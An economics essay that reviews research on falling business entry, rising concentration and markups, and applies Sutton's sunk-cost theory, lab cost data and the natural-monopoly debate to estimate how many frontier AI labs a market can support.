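In *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022) try to explain both a burst of growth and the slowdown that followed. In the industries they studied, American productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year from 1988 to 1995, 2.1 percent from 1996 to 2005, and 0.4 percent from 2006 to 2019.

Their model has efficient and less efficient firms, each of which can sell many products. Each extra product adds more overhead than the one before, which stops the most efficient firms from taking over every market. If overhead costs fall, for instance because better information technology makes a large company easier to run, efficient firms expand into new markets. Production becomes cheaper there and growth jumps.

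Growth slows once efficient firms are in most markets, because they increasingly have to compete with one another. The firm with the best version of a product, the leader, can charge more when its nearest competitor is inefficient. Suppose the best version is worth 30 percent more to customers than the next best, and an efficient firm is 10 percent more productive than an inefficient one. An efficient leader can then charge 1.43 times its cost (1.3 × 1.1) when its competitor is inefficient, but only 1.3 times its cost when its competitor is efficient. For an inefficient leader, these markups are 1.3 and 1.18. As efficient competitors become more common, firms expect less profit from improving a product, so they do less research.

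The average markup in the economy can still rise as sales shift to efficient firms, much as Autor and colleagues describe for superstar firms.

Aghion and colleagues also tried a version in which overhead costs stay the same and efficient firms become even more efficient. The table compares the two versions with the record, in percentage points of annual growth:

| | Speed-up after 1995 | Growth after 2005 compared with before 1996 |
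|---|---|---|
| Actual change | +1.31 | −0.42 |
| Effect of lower overhead costs | +0.31 | −0.25 |
| Effect of a larger efficiency advantage | +0.32 | −0.63 |

Both versions explain only about a quarter of the boom. Aghion and colleagues had to assume that research also became more expensive in the first version and cheaper in the second, which otherwise predicts too large a long-run slowdown. They chose these changes to make the model match the growth and concentration figures after 2005, so those matches don't test the theory. In the model, an improvement in technology can leave people worse off. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the larger efficiency advantage reduces welfare by the equivalent of 3.3 percent of consumption, because slower long-run growth outweighs the boom.

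To apply this theory to frontier AI, forecasters need to estimate how much overhead a lab adds when it enters another market, such as legal work or customer service. If a lab can sell the same general-purpose model in every market with little extra management, the most efficient labs should expand quickly and end up competing with one another in all of them. The theory predicts that the industry would then have a few large labs, shrinking margins within each lab and less incentive to invest in further improvements.

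In *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023) describe a similar expansion across places, using employment records from 1977 to 2013 that cover nearly every private US workplace. The leading service firms grew mainly by opening in more cities, especially small and medium-sized ones. National concentration rose while local concentration fell in all cities, though Smith and Ocampo's retail figures are a reason for caution. The largest firms' share of total employment stayed roughly stable because they increasingly specialised in the industries where concentration was rising.

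Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg explain this with new technologies that have a high fixed cost but reduce the marginal cost in every market a firm serves. For example, a scheduling system that costs $10 million a year and saves $2 per clinic visit pays for itself only above 5 million visits a year. A company with clinics in one city may never reach that number, but a national chain can, and the system then makes each additional city more profitable to enter.

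The theory implies a one-time rise in productivity as large firms expand. According to the Oman Observer's *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (2026), Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg suggested official statistics missed much of the gain. Aghion and colleagues point out that the theory does not cover long-run growth, so it does not predict a later slowdown.

The corresponding measurement for AI is the ratio of fixed to marginal cost, which is what a lab spends on developing a model divided by what it spends on serving one more customer. A high ratio favours labs that can sell to many kinds of customer.

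### How AI use affects concentration

AI may also change concentration among the companies that use it. Firooz, Leduc and Liu model firms that must pay a fixed cost to use AI in production (*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, August 2026 draft). At first, only large firms find this worthwhile. When AI becomes cheaper, these firms lower their costs and gain market share. As the price keeps falling, smaller firms adopt AI too and win back some of that share.

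In Firooz and colleagues' model, concentration rises and then falls as AI spreads. In their calibration, the sales share of the largest tenth of firms peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18 percent of American businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from here.

That forecast depends on a narrow margin. The calibration target for adoption was 18 percent, but the model produces 15.2 percent, almost exactly at the peak. Surveys disagree widely about adoption. In one poll of senior executives in four countries over the same months, about 70 percent reported active use. A model fitted to that figure might have a different turning point.

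Firooz and colleagues also compared industries, using the share of job advertisements that list AI skills as a sign of AI adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where this share grew one standard deviation more than average, the largest firm's share of sales rose 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The change fits the model, but each comparison included fewer than 90 industries, and the sales data covered only listed companies.

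In both periods, however, markups rose more in industries that adopted more AI. The model produces this result when cheaper AI drives adoption, because existing users keep part of the savings as higher margins. If a lower fixed cost of adoption were the main driver, average markups would eventually fall as smaller firms adopted AI. An industry can therefore become less concentrated while its markups rise.

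The model also includes the companies that produce AI, but in a very simplified form. It has many small producers, and entry works as in the formula of Covarrubias and colleagues. Firooz and colleagues assumed an entry cost and a 50 percent markup instead of estimating them from AI companies. Under these assumptions, halving the number of AI producers raises the effective price of AI by about 41 percent if each producer keeps its price the same, because users lose variety. Fewer small firms would then adopt AI, so concentration among frontier labs could increase concentration among their customers.

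We would need to know how the cost of bringing a competitive frontier model to market compares with the margin a new lab could expect to earn.

### What calibration cannot prove

A good fit shows only that a cause could have produced the trends. Akcigit and Ates compared slower diffusion with six alternatives, but not with unequal gains from software (De Ridder) or lower overhead costs (Aghion and colleagues). Models based on those two causes reproduce many of the same trends. So does *Mind the Knowledge Gap!* by Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco (2023), which uses a very different method, a simulation of many individual firms that innovate or imitate. Akcigit and Ates write that each trend may have its own leading causes and that slower diffusion need not be the only one.

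The theories make different predictions about markups within firms. If slower diffusion is the main cause, leading firms should have raised their own markups as their leads widened. De Ridder expects each firm's markup to stay about the same while high-markup firms grow. Aghion and colleagues expect markups within firms to fall, and in support they cite evidence that labour's share has risen within firms even as it fell overall. But De Loecker and colleagues found that companies with high markups had raised them further, which better fits Akcigit and Ates's account of slower diffusion. Economists still dispute how to measure markups, so this test is not yet decisive.

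The models are also poorly suited to predicting the number of frontier labs. Akcigit and Ates assume two firms in every industry, De Ridder allows only one active producer of each product, and Aghion and colleagues fix the number of firms in advance. Their measures of concentration show how sales are divided among these firms or how many products each firm sells. None would show whether a market for frontier models could support three labs or ten. The models are more useful for identifying which forces make a leader hard to catch, and the entry formula is a better starting point for estimating the number of labs.

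Another problem is that a model calibrated to national averages can reproduce falling entry and rising markups even if the two happened in entirely different industries. If one cause produced both, they should usually appear in the same industries. Albrecht and Decker have tested this by comparing industries.

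## Industry comparisons that test the causes

If one cause lowered firm entry throughout the American economy, entry should usually have fallen more in industries more exposed to that cause. Economists have tested this by comparing industries over the same decades. The results support software as a cause of concentration, but they are evidence against the popular view that one cause both raised markups and lowered entry.

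Suppose the entry rate fell by 4 percentage points in an industry where regulation doubled and by 3 points in one where it didn't change. Economists would attribute the 1-point difference to the extra regulation and the other 3 points to whatever affected both industries. With many industries, they fit a line whose slope shows how much more entry fell where the suspected cause grew more.

### Markups and dynamism

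In the models of Akcigit and Ates and of De Ridder, the change that raises markups also lowers entry, so industries where markups rose most should have lost the most dynamism. *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries* (Albrecht and Decker, 2025) could test this prediction without determining what raised markups.

They used the Business Dynamics Statistics to calculate the ordinary entry rate and three other measures of dynamism:

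- The employment entry rate is the share of workers employed by new firms. Albrecht and Decker prefer it to a count of firms because tiny firms are hard to count and matter little to the economy.
- Excess job reallocation is job reallocation minus the net change in employment. With 20 jobs created and 15 destroyed, it is 35 − 5 = 30.
- The high-growth share is the share of workers at firms that are new or grew very fast that year. A firm with 50 workers would have to add 67 to count.

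They also used eight measures of markups. Two come from De Loecker and colleagues' estimates for listed companies, and the other six use national accounts that include private firms. Four of those six divide an industry's revenue by its spending on energy, materials, labour or all variable inputs. The last two use Robert Hall's method, which infers marginal cost from how much an industry's inputs grow when its output grows. If $1.50 of extra sales requires $1 of extra inputs, the markup is 1.5.

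Between 1980–84 and 2013–17, markups and dynamism mostly changed in different sectors. Markups rose a lot in manufacturing and education, where the employment entry rate fell relatively little. In wholesale and retail, entry, reallocation and the high-growth share all fell steeply while markups hardly changed. In healthcare and social assistance, both entry and markups fell steeply. When Albrecht and Decker compared changes in markups and dynamism across 74 narrower industries, every slope was positive, meaning that dynamism had, if anything, held up better where markups rose more.

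About 54 industries in the national accounts can be compared between 1988–92 and 2015–19. The table shows the approximate percentage change in dynamism that went with a 1 percent rise in the markup, with larger industries given more weight. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate within about two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance.

| Markup measure | Employment entry rate | Excess job reallocation | High-growth share |
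|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues' markup | −0.37 (0.39) | −0.17 (0.16) | −0.14 (0.28) |
| Revenue ÷ energy spending | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.11 (0.03) | 0.03 (0.04) |
| Revenue ÷ labour spending | −0.47 (0.20) | −0.13 (0.12) | −0.41 (0.15) |

The comparison in the first row cannot by itself rule out a sizeable link between markups and entry. The average markup measured by De Loecker and colleagues rose by about a third. At a slope of −0.37, a rise of that size would go with a fall of about 10 percent in the employment entry rate, and at the edge of the 95 percent margin of error the fall would be about 28 percent. Albrecht and Decker add that their margins are probably too narrow, because some of the markups are themselves estimates.

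The case against a link rests on how many different tests failed to show one. Albrecht and Decker ran 448 long-run regressions with different measures, weights and industry definitions. Hardly any showed a significant negative link, and the typical result was close to zero when larger industries had more weight. They also followed industries for three years after a change in markups and again found typical effects near zero.

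The markup measure based on labour spending is the exception, because new and fast-growing firms lost more ground in industries where revenue rose most relative to payroll. Albrecht and Decker doubt that market power explains this, because automation can also shrink payroll and the other measures don't show the same pattern.

Even the national figures link rising markups to declining dynamism less clearly than a comparison of 1980 with 2016 suggests. In the data behind the Federal Reserve's *Rising Markups and Declining Business Dynamism* (2024), an earlier note by the same two economists, the average markup rose by about 10 percent between 1980 and 1987, and the employment entry rate rose by about a third. Part of the rise in entry was recovery from recession. Entry then fell by about 30 percent in five years while markups rose by another 5 percent.

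### How the modellers could answer

These results are hard to reconcile with the accounts of Akcigit and Ates, of De Ridder, and of De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey. The last of these combines changes in technology with a fall in the number of potential competitors, which means less entry and higher markups in the same market. De Loecker and his co-authors report that their model also reproduces cross-sectional patterns in the decline, but that doesn't explain why markups and entry changed in different industries.

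Each of these explanations could still be right if its cause affected every industry about equally. If knowledge diffusion slowed everywhere at once, for example, comparing industries would cancel out the effect and leave mostly noise.

They could also point out that high margins attract entrants. In the entry formula of Covarrubias and colleagues, a higher markup supports more firms. Markups and entry could therefore both rise in an industry with surging demand, which would hide the effect of barriers in other industries.

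De Ridder has a further answer. The efficient firms in his account spread across many markets, but the data for listed companies assign each company to one industry, so a retailer's gains from selling cloud computing could count as a higher markup in retail. The six measures from the national accounts are less affected by this problem, and five of them also show no negative link.

The first reply may well be right about the national trend, but it makes the models less useful for forecasting AI. A forecast for frontier AI assumes that industries where a cause is stronger end up less dynamic than others. If the cause was equally strong everywhere, evidence from the past forty years cannot confirm that assumption.

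The journal version of the study is more cautious than the 2025 draft. The draft's abstract ends by suggesting that market power "does not explain the decline in dynamism". In 2026, Albrecht and Decker reported only that they found no systematic negative correlation across industries. The newer wording is easier to defend because a missing correlation doesn't rule out a causal link.

### Software and other intangible capital

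The evidence on technology is mostly about concentration. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found that proprietary software, which a company builds for its own use and competitors cannot buy, accounted for most of the rise in industry concentration. The four largest firms in each industry gained disproportionately. Companies were spending about $250 billion a year on such software.

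Concentrated industries might buy more software because large firms can afford it. Bessen tried to remove this reverse effect by using instrumental variables, which are outside factors that affect software spending but should not affect concentration in any other way. The method works only if that assumption holds, and nobody can fully test it.

Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues followed about 5,000 firms in Census records for *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, which explains how the advantage could arise. A company finds the routines that work best at its most efficient site, writes them into software and copies them to every other site. Its marginal cost falls, and its sales grow faster than its workforce. If sales grow by 20 percent and employment by 10 percent at unchanged wages, payroll falls from 30 percent of revenue to 27.5 percent. Firms that were already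 large benefited more.

This could also explain the exception in Albrecht and Decker's results. If software lets large firms expand without hiring in proportion, payroll will shrink relative to revenue, and small new firms may lose customers even if no firm raises prices. Retail fits this account well, since large chains gained market share, entry fell steeply and markups stayed flat. But this is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested it directly.

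Crouzet and Eberly (2019), in *Understanding Weak Capital Investment*, looked at intangible capital more broadly, including brands and patents. Industry leaders drove most of its growth, and their market shares rose at the same time. The leaders' gains seemed to reflect higher productivity in some sectors and greater market power in others. A rise in intangible capital therefore suggests that an industry will become more concentrated, but it doesn't show whether customers will be better or worse off.

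Frontier labs have the features that these studies associate with concentration. A trained model is proprietary software that a company can copy to any number of servers. But unlike a retailer's ordering system, a model is also the product, so competitors can buy access to it and study how it behaves. A lab may therefore find its advantage harder to protect than Bessen's companies did.

### Federal rules and lobbying

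Many economists suspect that regulation has made it harder to start a firm. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) tests this idea with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rules in force each year. An algorithm estimates which industries each passage concerns. By this measure, waste management has more than ten times as much regulation as courier services.

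In a comparison of 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, regulation had no significant effect on start-ups, job creation or job destruction, either immediately or after one or two years. The comparison allowed for permanent differences between industries and for national ups and downs. Doubling regulation was associated with a start-up rate about 0.5 percentage points higher, but the margin of error runs from 1 point lower to 1.9 points higher. The average start-up rate was 10.6 percent, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

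When Goldschlag and Tabarrok split businesses by size, the only significant result was that large firms created more jobs as regulation grew. They treat this as evidence that rules don't reduce dynamism, but we would also expect it if rules helped large firms at the expense of small ones. Their start-up rate could miss some of the harm to small firms because it counts all new establishments, including new branches of old chains. Nationally, however, the rates of new firms and new establishments have moved closely together.

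In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Gutiérrez and Philippon asked whether new firms still enter profitable industries. They used Tobin's q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the cost of replacing their assets. Philippon explains in the NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* that a high q should attract new firms, because investors value firms at more than it would cost to build them. Entry responded to q until the late 1990s, but the response then fell to about zero. Gutiérrez and Philippon attribute this to regulation and lobbying, because rules held back small firms more than large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily.

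Growth in intangible capital is another possible explanation. Company accounts leave out much of what firms spend on software and know-how, so an industry's q can look high because its firms own valuable assets that don't appear on the books. A newcomer would have to build those assets too. Gutiérrez and Philippon report that economies of scale and technology do not explain the change, but unrecorded assets are hard to adjust for.

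#### Who bears the cost of compliance

Newer studies disagree on how the cost of rules varies with firm size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) estimates that firms spend an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bill on compliance work, and that this share has risen over time. The share peaks at firms with around 500 employees, so on these figures rules weigh most on firms that are trying to become big. It is 47 percent higher there than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest, which means the largest firms spend a greater share than the smallest.

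Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, reached a different result using federal agencies' estimates of what each major rule would cost. Small firms faced average costs of $9,093 per employee, and large firms $5,246. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies count different costs. A workshop that buys a new filter but has no compliance staff would show a high compliance cost in Singla's data and almost none in Trebbi and Zhang's.

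Singla then compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4 percent at large firms and fell by 1.5 percent at small ones. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend explains the result. Singla estimates that regulation accounts for 31 to 37 percent of the rise in concentration and markups. But rules cost small firms less than large ones until the early 2000s, so this explanation doesn't fit the first two decades of the decline.

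Large companies sometimes want stricter rules. Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 lobbying reports. They found that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support a restrictive rule than one at the 25th. The difference was greatest where compliance was mainly a fixed cost. In 2009, for example, Philip Morris backed federal tobacco regulation that its smaller competitors opposed. Singla found that large firms oppose most regulation but support rules that hurt small firms.

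Together, these studies make it plausible that regulation has helped large firms grow at the expense of small ones since about 2000. They are much weaker evidence that regulation caused the long fall in entry, which also happened in lightly regulated industries. If AI is regulated, the number of labs would depend more on the fixed costs of complying with the rules than on how many rules there are.

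### Slower growth of the workforce

Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2019), in *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, offer a simpler explanation for falling entry. If firms keep the same average size and the same chance of closing, the number of firms has to grow as fast as the workforce:

entry rate = exit rate + workforce growth

Suppose 8 percent of firms close each year. For the number of firms to keep pace with the workforce, the entry rate must be 10.5 percent if the workforce grows by 2.5 percent a year, but only 8.5 percent if it grows by 0.5 percent. Slower workforce growth therefore lowers the entry rate by 2 percentage points, even though starting a firm is no harder.

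American workforce growth has slowed since the late 1970s, mainly because of earlier changes in birth rates. Karahan and colleagues estimate that the slowdown explains more than half of the fall in the start-up rate. They tested this explanation by comparing states, because industries hire largely from the same national workforce and comparing industries would miss most of the effect. The start-up rate fell more in states where demographic change slowed workforce growth more. The theory also explains why existing firms' growth and survival at a given age have changed little.

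Albrecht and Decker cite Peters and Walsh, who propose that demographics link lower dynamism to higher markups. Karahan and colleagues' simpler account gives no particular reason for markups to rise, so it fits Albrecht and Decker's finding better than a theory in which one cause drives both trends. Slower workforce growth could have lowered entry nearly everywhere, while software and other causes raised concentration or markups in particular industries. Much of the fall in entry is therefore not evidence of how many frontier AI labs there will be.

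### AI users and AI developers

Few studies of this kind separate the companies that use AI from the companies that develop it. An exception is *Competition in the age of AI*, a July 2026 OECD working paper that draws on several company-level datasets. It finds that adopting non-generative AI was not associated with significant increases in market power. For generative AI, the evidence so far only describes which firms are exposed to it. This evidence suggests openings for smaller firms but also advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities.

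This partly conflicts with Firooz and colleagues' finding that markups rose more in American industries that adopted more AI. But their study covers a later period that includes generative AI, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

The results for developers point towards concentration. Markups grew faster with AI-related patenting, particularly in information and communications technology, where AI is something companies sell. Sales were also more concentrated where a few firms did more of the AI innovation. These are correlations, and companies with high markups can afford more research. Patents are also an imperfect guide to frontier labs, which can keep training methods secret instead of patenting them.

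*Competition in the age of AI* also reports that AI start-ups are numerous and well funded by venture capital, and that large incumbents buy many of them. Entry statistics count each start-up when it opens, but the market loses an independent competitor when an incumbent buys it. The number of AI start-ups could therefore grow for years without adding a lasting frontier lab.

### Ranking the causes

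The causes rank differently depending on the trend they are meant to explain. This order puts the best-supported first:

| Cause | Lower entry | Higher concentration or markups | Relevance to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary software and other intangibles | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Strong for concentration, from several datasets | High |
| Slower workforce growth | Strong, from comparisons of states | A proposed link to markups | Very low |
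| Regulation | Conflicting | Moderate, mainly since 2000 | Depends on future rules |
| Slower knowledge diffusion | Sensitive to modelling assumptions | Good fit in a model, some support from patents | Depends on how fast followers catch up |
| Rising market power as a cause of lower dynamism | Weak | Not applicable | Low |

Software and workforce growth rank close together, and workforce growth would rank first if only entry mattered. Slower diffusion ranks low because its best evidence comes from a calibrated model, though no study here measured diffusion by industry and found that it didn't matter.

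Demography is estimated to explain more than half of the fall in entry, and De Ridder's software model produces nearly all of it. Together these shares exceed the whole decline. The causes may overlap, since several obstacles can deter the same firm, but some of these estimates are probably too high.

Adding up differences between industries or firms to explain a national trend is also risky. If a rule shrinks small firms and their workers move to large ones, the gap between the two groups widens by both the small firms' losses and the large firms' gains, even though total employment is the same. Singla's estimate of 31 to 37 percent relies on the assumption that effects found by comparing firms and industries can be scaled up to the whole economy.

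Frontier AI is also far outside the range of industries in these comparisons. The typical industry in the data has thousands of firms, and no industry consists of a handful of companies each spending billions of dollars on a product that may be out of date within a year. The software studies give a reason to expect few labs, but how many depends on what it costs to build and run a competitive model.

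## The cost structure of frontier AI

Frontier labs have very large fixed costs and have kept raising them as their sales have grown. Economists expect such a market to have a few large firms. But copying last year's best model keeps getting cheaper, so many more companies can follow close behind the frontier than can work at it.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, broke down the costs of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports, while the Chinese figures come from the companies' stock-market filings.

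| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Computing for research and training | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve customers | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2,900 million (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
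| Total cost per dollar of revenue | $2.16 | $5.92 | $11.56 |

Epoch AI gives no separate figure for data, which labs license, commission or generate themselves.

Except for OpenAI, the bottom row looks like economies of scale, because the labs with less revenue spent more for each dollar of it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $2.60 per dollar. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue and should have spent less per dollar if the two labs had similar fixed costs, but it had evidently taken on much larger ones.

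Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the computing bill went to serving customers. Serving customers therefore cost under $3 billion, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

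If computing were the only marginal cost, Anthropic's markup in early 2026 would have been at least 5.5, compared with 1.7 on the 2025 figures. Different accounting may explain part of the jump. Yet Anthropic made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in those six months, based on the totals in Sacra's *Anthropic*. As in Syverson's formula, the revenue above marginal cost went toward fixed costs and left no profit.

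Final training runs are a surprisingly small part of those fixed costs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks.

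Suppose an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Ten such runs would cost $1.4 billion, less than a quarter of the roughly $6 billion of computing that Anthropic did not use for customers in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest probably went to experiments, abandoned runs and unreleased models.

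Some runs were probably much larger. A reply to backslashN points out that the claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Even so, many companies could afford a $140 million run, but they would lack the years of experiments from which Anthropic learned which run to do.

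### Scale, scope and tipping

Korinek and Vipra expect greater concentration partly because of economies of scale and scope. Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same Claude model writes software and reviews contracts, so its developer can enter a second market without paying to train another model. They also examine two threats to competition. One is tipping, in which a small lead attracts more customers, which increases the lead until one firm has nearly the whole market. The other is vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the supply chain.

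In 2024 the market showed few signs of tipping toward a single dominant firm. Korinek and Vipra calculated that users would prefer OpenAI's top model to the fourth-ranked lab's in only 57.7 percent of comparisons. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

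The description of prices as barely covering variable costs no longer fits, at least for Anthropic. But customers still switch easily, which makes the market less likely to tip toward one company. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. When Anthropic launched a legal product, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI.

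### How many labs a market can support

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why some markets stay concentrated no matter how large they become. In the simplest version of the theory, N equal firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to sell. Customers spend a fixed total, S. The margin is 1/N of the price, so five firms keep 20 cents of each dollar of sales and ten firms keep 10 cents.

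Each firm has sales of S/N and keeps 1/N of them, so it earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost, F. New firms enter until those earnings only just cover the fixed cost:

S/N² = F, and therefore N = √(S/F)

This is the entry formula of Covarrubias and colleagues, with a margin that shrinks as firms enter. Here are three cases:

| Yearly market size | Yearly fixed cost per lab | Labs | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
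| $150 billion | $6 billion | 5 | 2,000 |
| $600 billion | $6 billion | 10 | 1,000 |
| $600 billion | $24 billion | 5 | 2,000 |

If the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, the number of labs only doubles, because each new lab also lowers everyone's margin. If the fixed cost quadruples too, the number of labs doesn't change.

Sutton called a fixed cost endogenous when firms choose to raise it to win customers. A larger market gives them more reason to raise it. At a 20 percent margin, an extra tenth of a $150 billion market is worth $3 billion a year to a lab. In a $600 billion market it is worth $12 billion, so the lab can justify spending four times as much on research to win it. If every lab does the same, market shares don't change and all the labs have higher costs.

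Sutton tested the theory on food and drink industries in six countries. For standard goods such as salt, larger markets could be much less concentrated than smaller ones. Where firms competed through advertising, concentration stayed high even in large markets.

In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended the theory to research. Spending on research keeps a market concentrated only if a single research programme can win customers across most of it. Makers of flow meters, which measure moving liquids and gases, do a lot of research, but different uses need different technologies, so many firms survive. The market for general-purpose AI models looks much more concentrated by this test, because one model can serve almost every kind of customer. If the best models for law and for biology came to need separate research programmes, more labs could survive.

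### Whether the cost of entry grows with the market

Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than its total costs in 2025.

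These totals include the cost of serving customers, which is not a cost of entry. Anthropic's spending on computing for research and training rose roughly threefold, from $4.1 billion in 2025 to a yearly rate of about $12 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue rose about sevenfold on the same basis. If the whole market had grown as fast as Anthropic's revenue, Sutton's formula would give room for about 50% more labs. But Anthropic was gaining share from its competitors, so the market grew more slowly. If the market only tripled, the number of labs would not change.

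Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent and its computing costs by almost 80 percent. The company returned to a loss because it rented capacity at short notice and at higher prices, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It has also signed leases and purchase commitments worth $895.4 billion, about half of it due before 2031.

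Fixed costs have risen steeply enough that a growing market will probably not bring many new frontier labs. Two years of one company's accounts are not enough to show whether these costs have risen as fast as sales.

Anthropic's margin is higher than the simplest version of Sutton's theory predicts. Five equal labs selling identical models would keep 20 cents of each dollar of revenue after marginal costs, while Anthropic kept about 80. Customers must therefore see differences between models, or the labs had too little computing capacity to undercut one another. Larger margins could pay for more labs or for more research at existing ones, and Anthropic has so far spent the money on research.

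### Cheaper imitation and a moving frontier

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more out of the same computing power, has contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given result falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes a $140 million training run today would cost about $23 million in a year and $4 million in two.

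Leading labs apply the same efficiency improvements as their followers to much larger budgets. Suppose a leader and a follower both quadruple their spending and become six times as efficient each year. Their effective compute then grows 24-fold a year. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, it reaches each level of capability about nine months after the leader, and the delay stays constant. If the follower's budget doesn't grow, it needs about 15 months to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader has nearly 60 times the follower's effective compute, up from ten times at the start.

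The delay also depends on how quickly knowledge spreads. If the follower with a tenth of the budget learns about each new method six months late, its delay grows from nine months to twelve. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth hiding. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

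The frontier may also be moving faster than it used to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. If so, a follower that stays nine months behind now has a larger gap in capability than it did before.

Computing remains important even as methods improve, because researchers have to run experiments to find better methods. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab with more chips can test more ideas, so algorithmic progress depends partly on how much labs spend on computing.

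Cheap training is a problem for safety rules that rely on monitoring the largest computer clusters. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a model close to the frontier, backslashN argues, trailing developers might soon reach dangerous capabilities on clusters that nobody monitors. The number of frontier labs could stay small while the number of companies that a common rule should cover keeps growing.

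### The natural-monopoly argument

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that AI has this structure, and he later developed the case with Ganesh Sitaraman. Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarise and reject the argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. In their summary, AI has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, like a railway, and more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Narechania and Sitaraman propose remedies such as regulated prices and publicly funded competitors.

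The formal condition for a natural monopoly is that costs are subadditive: C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. Suppose each lab spends $6 billion on research, and answering all of the market's requests costs $30 billion, however many labs share the work. One lab could supply the whole market for $36 billion, two for $42 billion and five for $60 billion.

By this definition, any market with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost is a natural monopoly. A single firm would be the cheapest arrangement, but the market may still end up with several. Sutton's example meets the same condition and supports five firms. Only one survives if rivals with identical products cut prices to marginal cost, because none can recover its fixed cost at that price. Goldstein and Salib give the example of two ping-pong ball factories, each large enough to supply the whole world.

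Goldstein and Salib's main objection is that models don't stay ahead for long. Capability rises slowly with computing power, so a lab that spends far less ends up with a model that is only somewhat worse, and better methods make each level of capability cheaper to reach. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have regularly matched the frontier of about six months earlier. They also think user data has lost much of its importance because models increasingly learn in virtual environments that engineers build.

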